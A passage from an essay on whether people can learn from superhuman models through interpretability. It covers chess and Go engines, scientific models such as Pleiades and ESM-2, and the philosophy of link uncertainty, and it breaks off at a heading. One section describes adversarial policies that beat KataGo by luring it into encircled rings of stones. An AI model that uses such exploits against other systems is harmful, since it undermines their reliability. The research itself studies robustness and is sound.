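Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that language models have something that functions like the brain's "global workspace", the small part of brain activity that is available for deliberate reasoning and report while most processing is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this distinction by contrasting planning where to go shopping with adjusting your posture without noticing.

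The Jacobian lens is a method for finding concepts that the model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures how a pattern of activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. For example, when the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

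The finding comes with several of the kinds of evidence described above:

- **Causal effect.** According to a summary of the paper, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, the patterns causally affect Claude's performance on reasoning tasks even though they are smaller than other patterns in the network.
- **Removal.** When the researchers stopped Claude from using these patterns, it still held normal conversations but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".
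- **Reproduction.** Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model, so the method at least works outside Anthropic.

The removal experiment addresses a weakness of probes, which can find information that a model never uses. Its evidence is strongest if removing the same amount of other activity does less damage, and the small size of the patterns suggests that this might be the case. A null test of the lens would run it on a randomised model, which shouldn't appear to have a workspace. A known-answer test would train a model to keep a particular word in mind without saying it, then check whether the lens finds the word. Readers should look for both tests before they rely on the lens to identify what a model is thinking about.

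Even if the lens passes every test, it could easily miss a concept that only the machine has and that has no word, because it looks for concepts that a model can put into words.

### What would justify trusting a method beyond the known cases

In every test with a human answer key, somebody already knew the answer, such as the chip's design or the planted secret. Nobody can check an interpretation of what makes a chess engine better than every grandmaster, so trusting it means extrapolating from cases where the method was right.

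Extrapolation can be scientific. Astronomers who trusted early telescopes also went beyond what they could check by other means. But people need a reason to think the new case resembles the old ones, and superhuman content could differ in ways that make the methods fail. It may be rarer than familiar content, as in Korznikov and colleagues' simulation, or consist of many weak cues with no distinct features.

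The trend in a method's results across known cases would help researchers judge whether it will work on stronger models. One successful example can't show that trend. If a method recovers 80% of the known concepts in weak, strong and grandmaster-level chess networks alike, it is reasonable to expect something similar slightly above grandmaster level. If the figure falls from 80% to 60% to 40% as the networks get stronger, that expectation isn't reasonable. The tests should include rare concepts, and concepts that models learned naturally as well as planted ones.

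Researchers can also imitate the superhuman case by using interpreters who know much less than the person checking their work. For example, people who barely know the rules of chess could study a grandmaster-level network and write down what they think it has learned, and a grandmaster could then mark their answers. These novices would be in roughly the same position as grandmasters studying a superhuman engine. If they regularly discovered real chess ideas that they hadn't known, there would be much better reason to believe grandmasters who use the same method on a stronger network. The experiment would not test whether the method can find concepts that grandmasters can't understand, because the grandmaster has to understand the answers to mark them.

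It would also help to know why a method works. TopK recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common but fewer than half when they weren't, so anyone using it on a chess engine has reason to ask how common the engine's important features are likely to be. With enough results like this, researchers could predict where a method should work and check whether a superhuman model meets the conditions. They mostly can't yet, because they don't know what a large model's features are or how often each one matters.

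Some checks need no extrapolation, because researchers can run them directly on the superhuman chess engine. They can compare the engine with randomised copies, test whether an interpretation predicts the effect of a new intervention, and see whether methods with different assumptions agree. Agreement between two sparse autoencoders is weaker evidence, since both could make the same mistake. An interpretation that passes all these checks may still be wrong about chess, but it deserves some trust as a description of the engine. If it also predicts which unfamiliar positions the engine will play differently from a grandmaster, it has passed a test on the part of the engine's play for which no human had the answers.

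## Teaching experts what game-playing machines know

Board games are the clearest test of whether people can learn from a superhuman model, because the rules decide who wins. Researchers can measure how far ahead the machine is, then see whether players who study it make better moves. In Go, no human player has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo rating scale, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With a gap that large, the best human should win about one game in 1,600. However, AlphaGo Zero earned its rating against other programs, because people would have lost almost every game.

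### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Like Leela, AlphaZero combines a network with a search program. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues studied only the network. They trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games to look for 116 concepts they had defined themselves and others from Stockfish 8, an engine with hand-written rules for judging things like king safety.

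The study included null tests that ran the same probes on the bare board and on the untrained network. For many concepts, the probes did badly on both and began to do well only after the network had trained for about 32,000 of its million steps.

The researchers also tried to predict the network's estimate of who would win from nothing but the difference in the number of each kind of piece:

$$v\approx\tanh(w_P d_P+w_N d_N+w_B d_B+w_R d_R+w_Q d_Q+b).$$

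Here $d_Q$ is the player's number of queens minus the opponent's, $w_Q$ is the weight of a queen, and $b$ is a constant. Divided by the weight of a pawn, the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen, even though nobody had programmed these values into AlphaZero.

Before seeing the other results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, compared games played by versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He thought that the program first learned what pieces are worth and later learned about king safety. The researchers found the same order when they probed the network's internals. This agreement is good evidence because Kramnik had based his interpretation on the program's games instead.

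The probes explain the early layers much better than the late ones. Most scores stopped rising about halfway through the network, and most of the patterns that a label-free method found in later layers remain unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a grandmaster-level network that plays without search. Their probes identified concepts such as knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that late layers "think like aliens". A more ordinary explanation is that a network can discard information about an outpost once it has used it to choose a move.

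Probe accuracy also fell by about ten percentage points for many concepts when Lomasov and colleagues moved from ordinary chess to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. They take this as a sign of memorised patterns. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, perhaps because they had only 40 positions per concept.

### Extracting concepts nobody had named

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for knowledge that people lack. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that someone can learn and use on a new problem. They assume that a direction $v$ in the network's activity can represent a concept.

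To find such directions without labels, they used the records of AlphaZero's search. For any position, these contain the line of play that the program preferred and worse lines that it rejected. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same step of a worse one, they solved

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for all } t\le T.$$

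The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of $v$, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. Suppose the activity were three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (4, 1, 1) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives the lines scores of 5 and 1, separating them by the second number alone. A working version also needs a minimum gap between the scores, because otherwise a $v$ of all zeros would qualify. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck at a merely good one. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

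The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random test positions, which suggests that part of the benefit had little to do with the concept.

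To test for novelty, they then tried to rebuild each direction from patterns of activity in human games, and again from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if the version rebuilt from AlphaZero's games was always more accurate. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty filter measures how much a concept differs from human play, so a concept can pass it without offering any insight. Beginners' games might also contain patterns that grandmasters' games lack, because beginners get into positions that grandmasters avoid. The teachability filter partly guards against this, since the student had to learn moves that the strongest version of AlphaZero would play.

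### What four grandmasters learned

Four current or former world champions then tried to learn the surviving concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess player's blog post about the study, names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Each player had different concepts, so the researchers could try 13 in all.

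| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version changes the score to 7 of 15, which makes the gain 9 percentage points, but still reports a gain of 6.

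The gain was only 11 more correct answers. If every attempt were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be 4 to 40 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger than that because attempts by the same player on the same concept aren't independent.

Schut and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Whole-number changes with that pattern and average imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported error. The gain may still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

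A small sample is not the study's only weakness:

- **No control group.** Players might improve because they got used to the format, or because they learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think that top players are less prone to it, since they search for unusual ideas anyway. Their machine students had a control condition, and their human students did not.
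- **Different puzzles.** The final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. The researchers divided them at random, which prevents deliberate bias but not bad luck, and with four puzzles per concept a single easy one is worth 25 percentage points.
- **AlphaZero as the judge.** A "correct" answer was the move AlphaZero chose. A player who found an equally good alternative got no credit.

A better trial would fix all three problems. A control group would study AlphaZero's lines in equally hard positions that don't share a concept. Half the players would get one set of puzzles first and the other half would get it last, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. An independent engine would score each move by whether it keeps the advantage. The trial could also include positions where the concept's typical move is a mistake, to catch players who had merely learned to play oddly. If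 half the observed gain came from general practice, such a trial would need about 300 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the other half. At 13 puzzles a player, that is more than 20 players per group.

Even with a clean result, it would be unclear what the players had learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work a few moves later, though the extra bishop move looks like a waste of time. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

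*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* argues that grandmasters often know such an idea but miss the move because they calculate less well than the machine. Provoking a weakness is indeed an old idea. Asking each player to list candidate moves would help test this explanation, since a player who lists the bishop move and then rejects it has had the idea but miscalculated.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They therefore have a direction in the network and a set of examples, but no statement of the concept that anyone could check. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The study is decent evidence that examples chosen using a network's internals can help experts agree with the network more often, but weak evidence that the experts learned 13, eight, or any particular number of new concepts.

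### What Go players learned

Go provides far more data. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the one chosen by KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in winning chances, in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97.

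The quality of Go players' moves had barely changed in 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, novel moves (the first in each game to leave all recorded sequences) scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so novel moves still scored lower, but only by 0.09 points.

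The timing alone can't show that the programs caused this. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Soldiers probably also had less time to practise, so the comparison isn't perfect. The review also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

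Memorising the machine's moves does not seem to explain all of the players' improvement. Players certainly copied some moves, since *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of a strong program much more often since 2017. But when Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would not help.

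These tests rule out memorising whole openings but not smaller patterns, which matter a great deal in Go because much of the early play takes place in separate corners. A board can be new as a whole while every corner follows a sequence the player has memorised. The improvement in moves that differ from KataGo's could also come from players copying its second-best option or another program's choice. Professionals clearly learned something they could use in new games, but the data don't show whether they understood why a pattern works or had a good sense of when to use it. Altered positions in which the usual pattern fails would be a better test, as in chess.

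### The flaw in the Go programs

KataGo, the judge in that study, turned out to have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat it. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, without playing Go well.

The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. In one game shown on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo could have saved its ring as late as move 210, but lost it on move 217. A later version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the attack can succeed even when KataGo's search is increased to ten million visits to positions before each move.

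Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned how it won. He then beat several top programs without a computer's help. This may be the clearest case so far of a person learning from a machine something that nobody had known, because he won under the ordinary rules of Go and the score didn't depend on any machine's evaluation. However, he learned a fact about Go programs rather than an improvement to Go strategy, since human opponents would see the danger.

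KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at a fairly low search setting. After the developers added examples of the new attack, another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits per move. The extra training made the attack harder but did not eliminate it. Pelrine learned one of the newer attacks as well. The researchers also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and it had the same weakness.

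Whether Go programs are superhuman depends on the task, although a forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, concludes that they aren't. KataGo is superhuman at beating professionals who play normally, but not at beating everyone who knows about the rings. Elo ratings hide this difference because they rank all players on a single scale, which can't describe three players who beat one another in a circle. Wang, a novice, easily beat the adversary that beats KataGo, according to *Human games*, although KataGo would easily beat him. The adversary was planning for a weak version of KataGo rather than a human, so it may have been below its best.

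### Treating the machine as an authority

After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top player, said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. Ke Jie had good reason to defer to a program that always beat him, but its loss to AlphaGo Zero shows that its play was also flawed.

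Separate training runs of the same program can produce networks that favour different moves. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero at a well-known choice for Black in the Ruy Lopez opening. Before any search, two of the networks assigned the Berlin defence probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two assigned it 6% and 8% and strongly favoured a pawn move. Many human experts consider the two replies equally good. A researcher who had studied only one of these networks could easily have mistaken a preference that arose by chance in training for a fact about chess.

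The ring weakness probably has little effect on Shin and colleagues' results, because they scored only the first 60 moves and the rings matter much later. A bigger concern is that professionals who train with programs like KataGo may learn to play like it, and KataGo would then score their moves highly partly because they resemble its own. A similar concern applies to Schut and colleagues, who chose positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. A lead of 75 Elo points corresponds to scoring about 61% against the weaker version, so the stronger one is more likely to be right about such a position but could still be wrong.

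An engine's record of wins is a good reason to trust it in the kinds of positions that produced the record. In an unusual position, someone has to check its advice by playing on, preferably against an opponent who is trying to refute it. Interpreting the network more accurately can't replace this check, because a faithful account of how KataGo judges whether a group is safe would reproduce its mistake about ring-shaped groups.

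## Learning about nature from scientific models

A chess player can test an engine's advice by playing on and seeing who wins, but a biologist may need new patients and several years of work to test what a model has learned about a disease. The interpreters may also have misread the model, and the model itself may be wrong about the disease.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, describes the situation with three functions. Let $f$ be the natural process, $h$ the function the model has learned, and $p$ the interpreter's simplified version of $h$. Critics of interpretability usually ask how far $p$ is from $h$, whereas a scientist mainly wants to know how far $p$ is from $f$. If $d$ is the average size of the difference between two sets of predictions, then

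$$d(p,f)\le d(p,h)+d(h,f).$$

A rather inaccurate description of a model can still be a good theory of nature. Suppose an interpretation's predictions differ from the model's by 3 percentage points on average, and the model's differ from the truth by 5. The interpretation is off by at most 8 points, and could be off by as little as 2 if the interpreter mostly simplified away the model's errors.

The formula covers only the cases where someone measured the errors. A model that recognises pneumonia partly from the type of X-ray machine may do well at one hospital and badly at another.

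### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks the gap between the model and nature matters more than the gap between the model and its interpreters. Sullivan (2022) uses the term "link uncertainty" for doubt about whether what a model has learned corresponds to the real process it predicts. One of her examples is a model that predicted schizophrenia, attention-deficit disorder and severe diabetes more accurately than its competitors, but was more opaque. The scientists seem to have given up understanding for accuracy.

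Sullivan calls opacity "largely an external problem". In her view, scientists don't need the details of a model's computation, but they do need evidence that connects the general features it relies on to the thing they want to understand. For example, a network that classifies photographs of moles and one that is said to tell people's sexual orientation from their faces are both opaque. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so the first network can help them understand the disease. There is no comparable evidence linking faces to sexual orientation, and the second network may be responding to grooming or camera angles.

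Until researchers reduce the link uncertainty, a model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how things might work. Traditional modellers usually begin with a theory or hypothesis about the link. Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* points out that machine-learning models come from data instead, so scientists have to establish the link afterwards. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares them to toy models, which can teach people something without resembling their subject closely. Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining what produces it.

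Critics reply that Sullivan's claim works only for a weak sense of "understanding", and that someone who wants to explain a phenomenon with a model has to understand the model too. This objection seems right for superhuman models. People can guess roughly what a mole classifier looks at because they can see the mole. When they can't guess, interpreters have to find the features a model relies on before anyone can look for evidence that those features matter in nature. Sullivan accepts in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that there is an internal problem as well as an external one. The more serious a mistake would be, the more transparency and outside validation people should demand.

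### Guesses that someone will check

Eamon Duede, also a philosopher, argued in 2023 that a model's opacity is harmless if scientists use the model only to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means. In his view, the origin of a hypothesis doesn't matter once there is evidence for it. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right.

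His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time. They then checked which inputs affected its accuracy most, and narrowed the measurements down to three. They combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured a simple relation between it and the signature. The first version had counterexamples, but they proved a corrected version without referring to the network in the proof.

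Duede's other example, about earthquakes, is less reassuring. A neural network predicted where aftershocks occur with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Researchers found that three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede takes this as a gain in understanding that doesn't depend on knowing how the network works.

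In 2019, however, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a very simple statistical model did about as well as the network. Its two inputs were the distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. The stress quantities may therefore have mattered largely because stress falls off with distance. Duede could answer that the context of justification is supposed to work this way, since other scientists checked the idea and corrected it. But people who follow a misleading hint from an opaque model still lose time and money.

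Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, ask when such hints are worth following. They treat the decision as a cost-benefit calculation. A hypothesis $H$ is worth pursuing to the extent that the expected epistemic value of doing so exceeds the expected practical cost:

$$P(H)=\mathrm{EEV}(H)-\mathrm{EPC}(H).$$

The expected value of testing a hypothesis is an average over three outcomes, in which scientists accept the hypothesis, reject it or remain undecided. Suppose a test uses resources worth 6 units and always gives a clear answer. Accepting the hypothesis would be worth 50 units and rejecting it 2. If the chance of acceptance is 10%, the test is barely worth doing, since $0.1\times 50+0.9\times 2-6=0.8$. If support from a model raises the chance to 20%, the expected value rises to 5.6. A model can also reduce the time and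 resources the work takes. AlphaFold predicts in seconds a protein structure that could take months to determine by experiment, and its public database holds more than 214 million predictions.

Duede thinks a model's accuracy on data held back from training is enough to justify following its suggestions. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues disagree, because a model can do well on such data by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Scientists also check whether a suggestion fits what they already know. This check is sensible, but it makes them likely to discard the unexpected suggestions that a superhuman model was supposed to provide.

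### Rediscovering gravity

The most secure interpretations of scientific models are rediscoveries, in which researchers recover from a network something that was already in the textbooks. Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of data about the motions of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. One part of the network learned a force between each pair of bodies. The researchers then had a program search for a short formula that gave the same forces, and it found Newton's law:

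$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

The masses also came out accurately, though nobody had supplied them.

The interpretation tested the method on real data against a known answer, which three centuries of astronomy have independently checked, but it added nothing to physics. The researchers also gave the network a lot of help. They assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion, and that the laws of nature are the same in every place and direction. They also built the network out of forces between pairs of bodies, which made it easier to look for a law about such forces.

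Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with much less help. They trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula in the same way. The resulting formula differed from Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Good predictions of orbits don't show that a model contains a theory of gravity, which weakens the argument that a model that outperforms scientists must contain a scientific discovery.

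Wetzel and colleagues say that verifying that a network has learned a concept somebody already has in mind is usually easier than discovering a concept nobody had. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues report the philosopher Florian Boge's more pessimistic observation that the few cases in which scientists seem to have identified a concept inside a network involve toy problems they already knew how to describe.

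### Known biology in protein and genome models

Protein models are a harder test than models of planetary orbits because they are much larger and nobody builds the answer into their design. Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences roughly as a language model learns from text. They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that closely matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds another molecule. The features covered as many as 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the layer's individual neurons.

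Biologists had already recorded these concepts in databases, and ESM-2 was trained on protein sequences without those records. Agreement between the features and the records is therefore a check on the interpretations, at least if a randomised copy of the network doesn't agree with the records equally well. Sparse autoencoders have failed that kind of test on language models. Sometimes a feature was active on a protein whose record didn't mention the concept. Some of those records turned out to be incomplete, so interpreting the model added slightly to biological knowledge.

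Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the tree of life, provides a similar example. One of its features was active on prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA, and on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. The label "DNA that came from a virus" therefore fits the feature better than "prophage". Biologists could correct the label because they already knew where the short pieces come from. If they hadn't known, the activity on those pieces might have looked like a flaw in the feature.

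### A new marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* on its website. The paper claims a new finding from Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters made by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from ordinary DNA, from the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and from data on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente's preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025), reports high accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

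Prima Mente built the Alzheimer's detector using more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. No person could read that much DNA, so the detector is superhuman in one sense, but it performed only about as well as the leading protein tests.

Researchers already knew that methylation differs in Alzheimer's, and Goodfire expected the model to rely on it. Researchers also knew that the lengths of DNA fragments can help detect cancer. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) had compared 48 stroke patients with 20 healthy people. But according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically explored fragment length in Alzheimer's.

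Using probes, Goodfire found that the model's last layer contained information about both methylation and fragment length. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the detector's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with length. But this analysis used gradients, which only estimate the effect of removing a feature. Length is also such a simple property of the input that a random network might represent it too.

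As further evidence, Goodfire plotted the model's activity in three dimensions and found that the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. The curve had an unusual shape near 167 base pairs, the length of the DNA wound around a single protein spool plus a short piece of linking DNA. This is hard to interpret because the post describes the curvature there as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

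Goodfire tested the idea without the model by computing seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs for a simple classifier. The researchers repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 that were selected at least 90 times. They then tried the classifier on 25 people from a different study, did the same for alternative kinds of measurement, and tried their final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset.

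| Classifier based on | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier, tried on Parkinson's | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about Alzheimer's in these two groups of people, but it is much less clear whether it is better than methylation. The intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13, so the difference of 0.23 would be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero if the two results were independent. They aren't independent, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so comparing the results person by person could be more precise.

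The Parkinson's result suggests that the marker isn't a general sign of brain disease, but other explanations remain. Other researchers have found unusual fragment patterns in people with autoimmune, vascular and liver disease, probably because of inflammation in some cases. If the Alzheimer's patients had more vascular disease than the healthy volunteers, the classifier might have been detecting that. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could track something other than the disease, and that an interpretation can't show whether the features reflect biology or "artifacts of data collection". This is link uncertainty, and the company says that testing the mechanism was beyond the scope of its work.

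It is also hard to say how much credit the interpretation deserves. Someone who knew the cancer research could have tried fragment length in Alzheimer's without any model, and Goodfire says that this research helped it choose its seven measures. Goodfire calls the contribution "hypothesis triage", meaning that Pleiades gave it a reason to try fragment length before many other things, and that claim is reasonable. But its *Life Sciences* page calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" obtained by reverse-engineering a model of this type, which data from twenty-five people can't support.

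No independent group appears to have published a replication yet. Goodfire says tests in larger groups are under way, and the trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is conducting studies that follow people over time.

### Experiments that physicists had to work out afterwards

Physicists have had clearer success in learning from machine-made designs. Mario Krenn, the first author of the 2022 review on scientific understanding, helped develop MELVIN, a program that combined standard optical components and calculated what each arrangement would do. In 2016 it found ways to produce quantum states that the team hadn't managed to design by hand. The physicists could confirm by calculation that a design worked before they understood why. After studying one design, they extracted a general technique, entanglement by path identity, and realised that it extended an idea from a 1991 experiment.

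A later program produced designs for gravitational-wave detectors, instruments that measure the tiny stretching of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 designs that outperform, in simulations, the plans human experts made under similar assumptions. Physicists have explained some of the designs but not others.

The physics was known beforehand in these cases, so link uncertainty is low. A design that works in a good simulation will probably work in the laboratory if someone can build it. Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University built one machine-designed quantum experiment and confirmed in 2024 that it worked as the program had predicted. The interpretation added a principle that physicists could use in new designs without the program, which is the kind of understanding de Regt's criterion requires.

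However, the physicists were interpreting the programs' output. MELVIN had no trained network to look inside. Its success is good evidence that people can learn from machine-made designs when reliable theory lets them check every design, but weaker evidence about models such as Pleiades, where researchers are still trying to find the theory.

### Is a source of guesses a science?

If a laboratory test provides all the evidence for a hypothesis, interpreting the model that suggested it seems to contribute only a guess. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, and its origin in a daydream doesn't make daydreaming a science. Perhaps interpreting a network's features is also just a way to get ideas, even though it costs more than daydreaming.

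The comparison to daydreaming about snakes fails if interpretations of models are right more often than other guesses. No one has found that such daydreams reliably lead to correct chemistry. A method whose testable hypotheses were right more often than those of experts would be a scientific instrument, and other people could check its success rate.

A fairly simple trial could measure this. Researchers would collect hypotheses from interpretations of a model and from other sources, such as experts working without the model, simple statistics on the same data, and interpretations of a randomised copy. They would also include the model's top-ranked predictions, because Duede's argument implies that an uninterpreted model may be just as useful as an interpreted one. A laboratory would then test all the hypotheses without knowing their sources.

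If 15% of the hypotheses from interpretation survived testing, compared with 5% from experts, a scientist would need about seven tests per success instead of 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the trial would need about 140 hypotheses from each source. Nobody can run 140 clinical studies for this purpose, but many laboratories can test hundreds of mutated proteins at once. The researchers would have to choose the hypotheses in advance and report every failure, because a company that announces only its best result could have any success rate.

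Goodfire's study resembles a small version of this trial, since it used the same procedure to test one hypothesis drawn from the model and two from earlier research. The hypothesis from the model did best, but one comparison can't establish a success rate.

A raw success rate has an obvious weakness, which is that people can raise it by proposing safe hypotheses. To prevent this, the interpreters and a group of outside experts could each state a probability for every hypothesis before the test. If the interpreters say $p_I$ and the experts say $p_E$, the interpreters' score is

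$$\log_2\frac{p_I}{p_E}\quad\text{if it is true, and}\quad\log_2\frac{1-p_I}{1-p_E}\quad\text{if it is false.}$$

Suppose the interpreters give a hypothesis a 30% chance and the experts give it 5%. The interpreters gain 2.6 bits if it is true and lose 0.44 if it is false. Over many such hypotheses, they make a net gain if more than about 15% are true. They gain nothing by proposing what everyone already believes, because then the two probabilities are the same.

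Some other measures assess machine-made ideas before anyone tests them. Gu and Krenn asked leaders of research groups to rate 4,451 ideas from a program, and according to Curtis-Trudel and colleagues, the experts rated nearly a quarter as interesting or very interesting. But interesting ideas often turn out to be wrong. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also cite a study in which expert researchers carried out ideas from language models and from human experts, and reviewers judged the language models' ideas less fruitful than the human experts' ideas.

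A high score would show that interpretation works as a method of finding hypotheses, which would make it at least a useful craft. The interpreters might still be wrong that the model contains the idea they attribute to it, since they could do well by using its activity as a prompt for their own expertise.

### The defence of after-the-fact explanation

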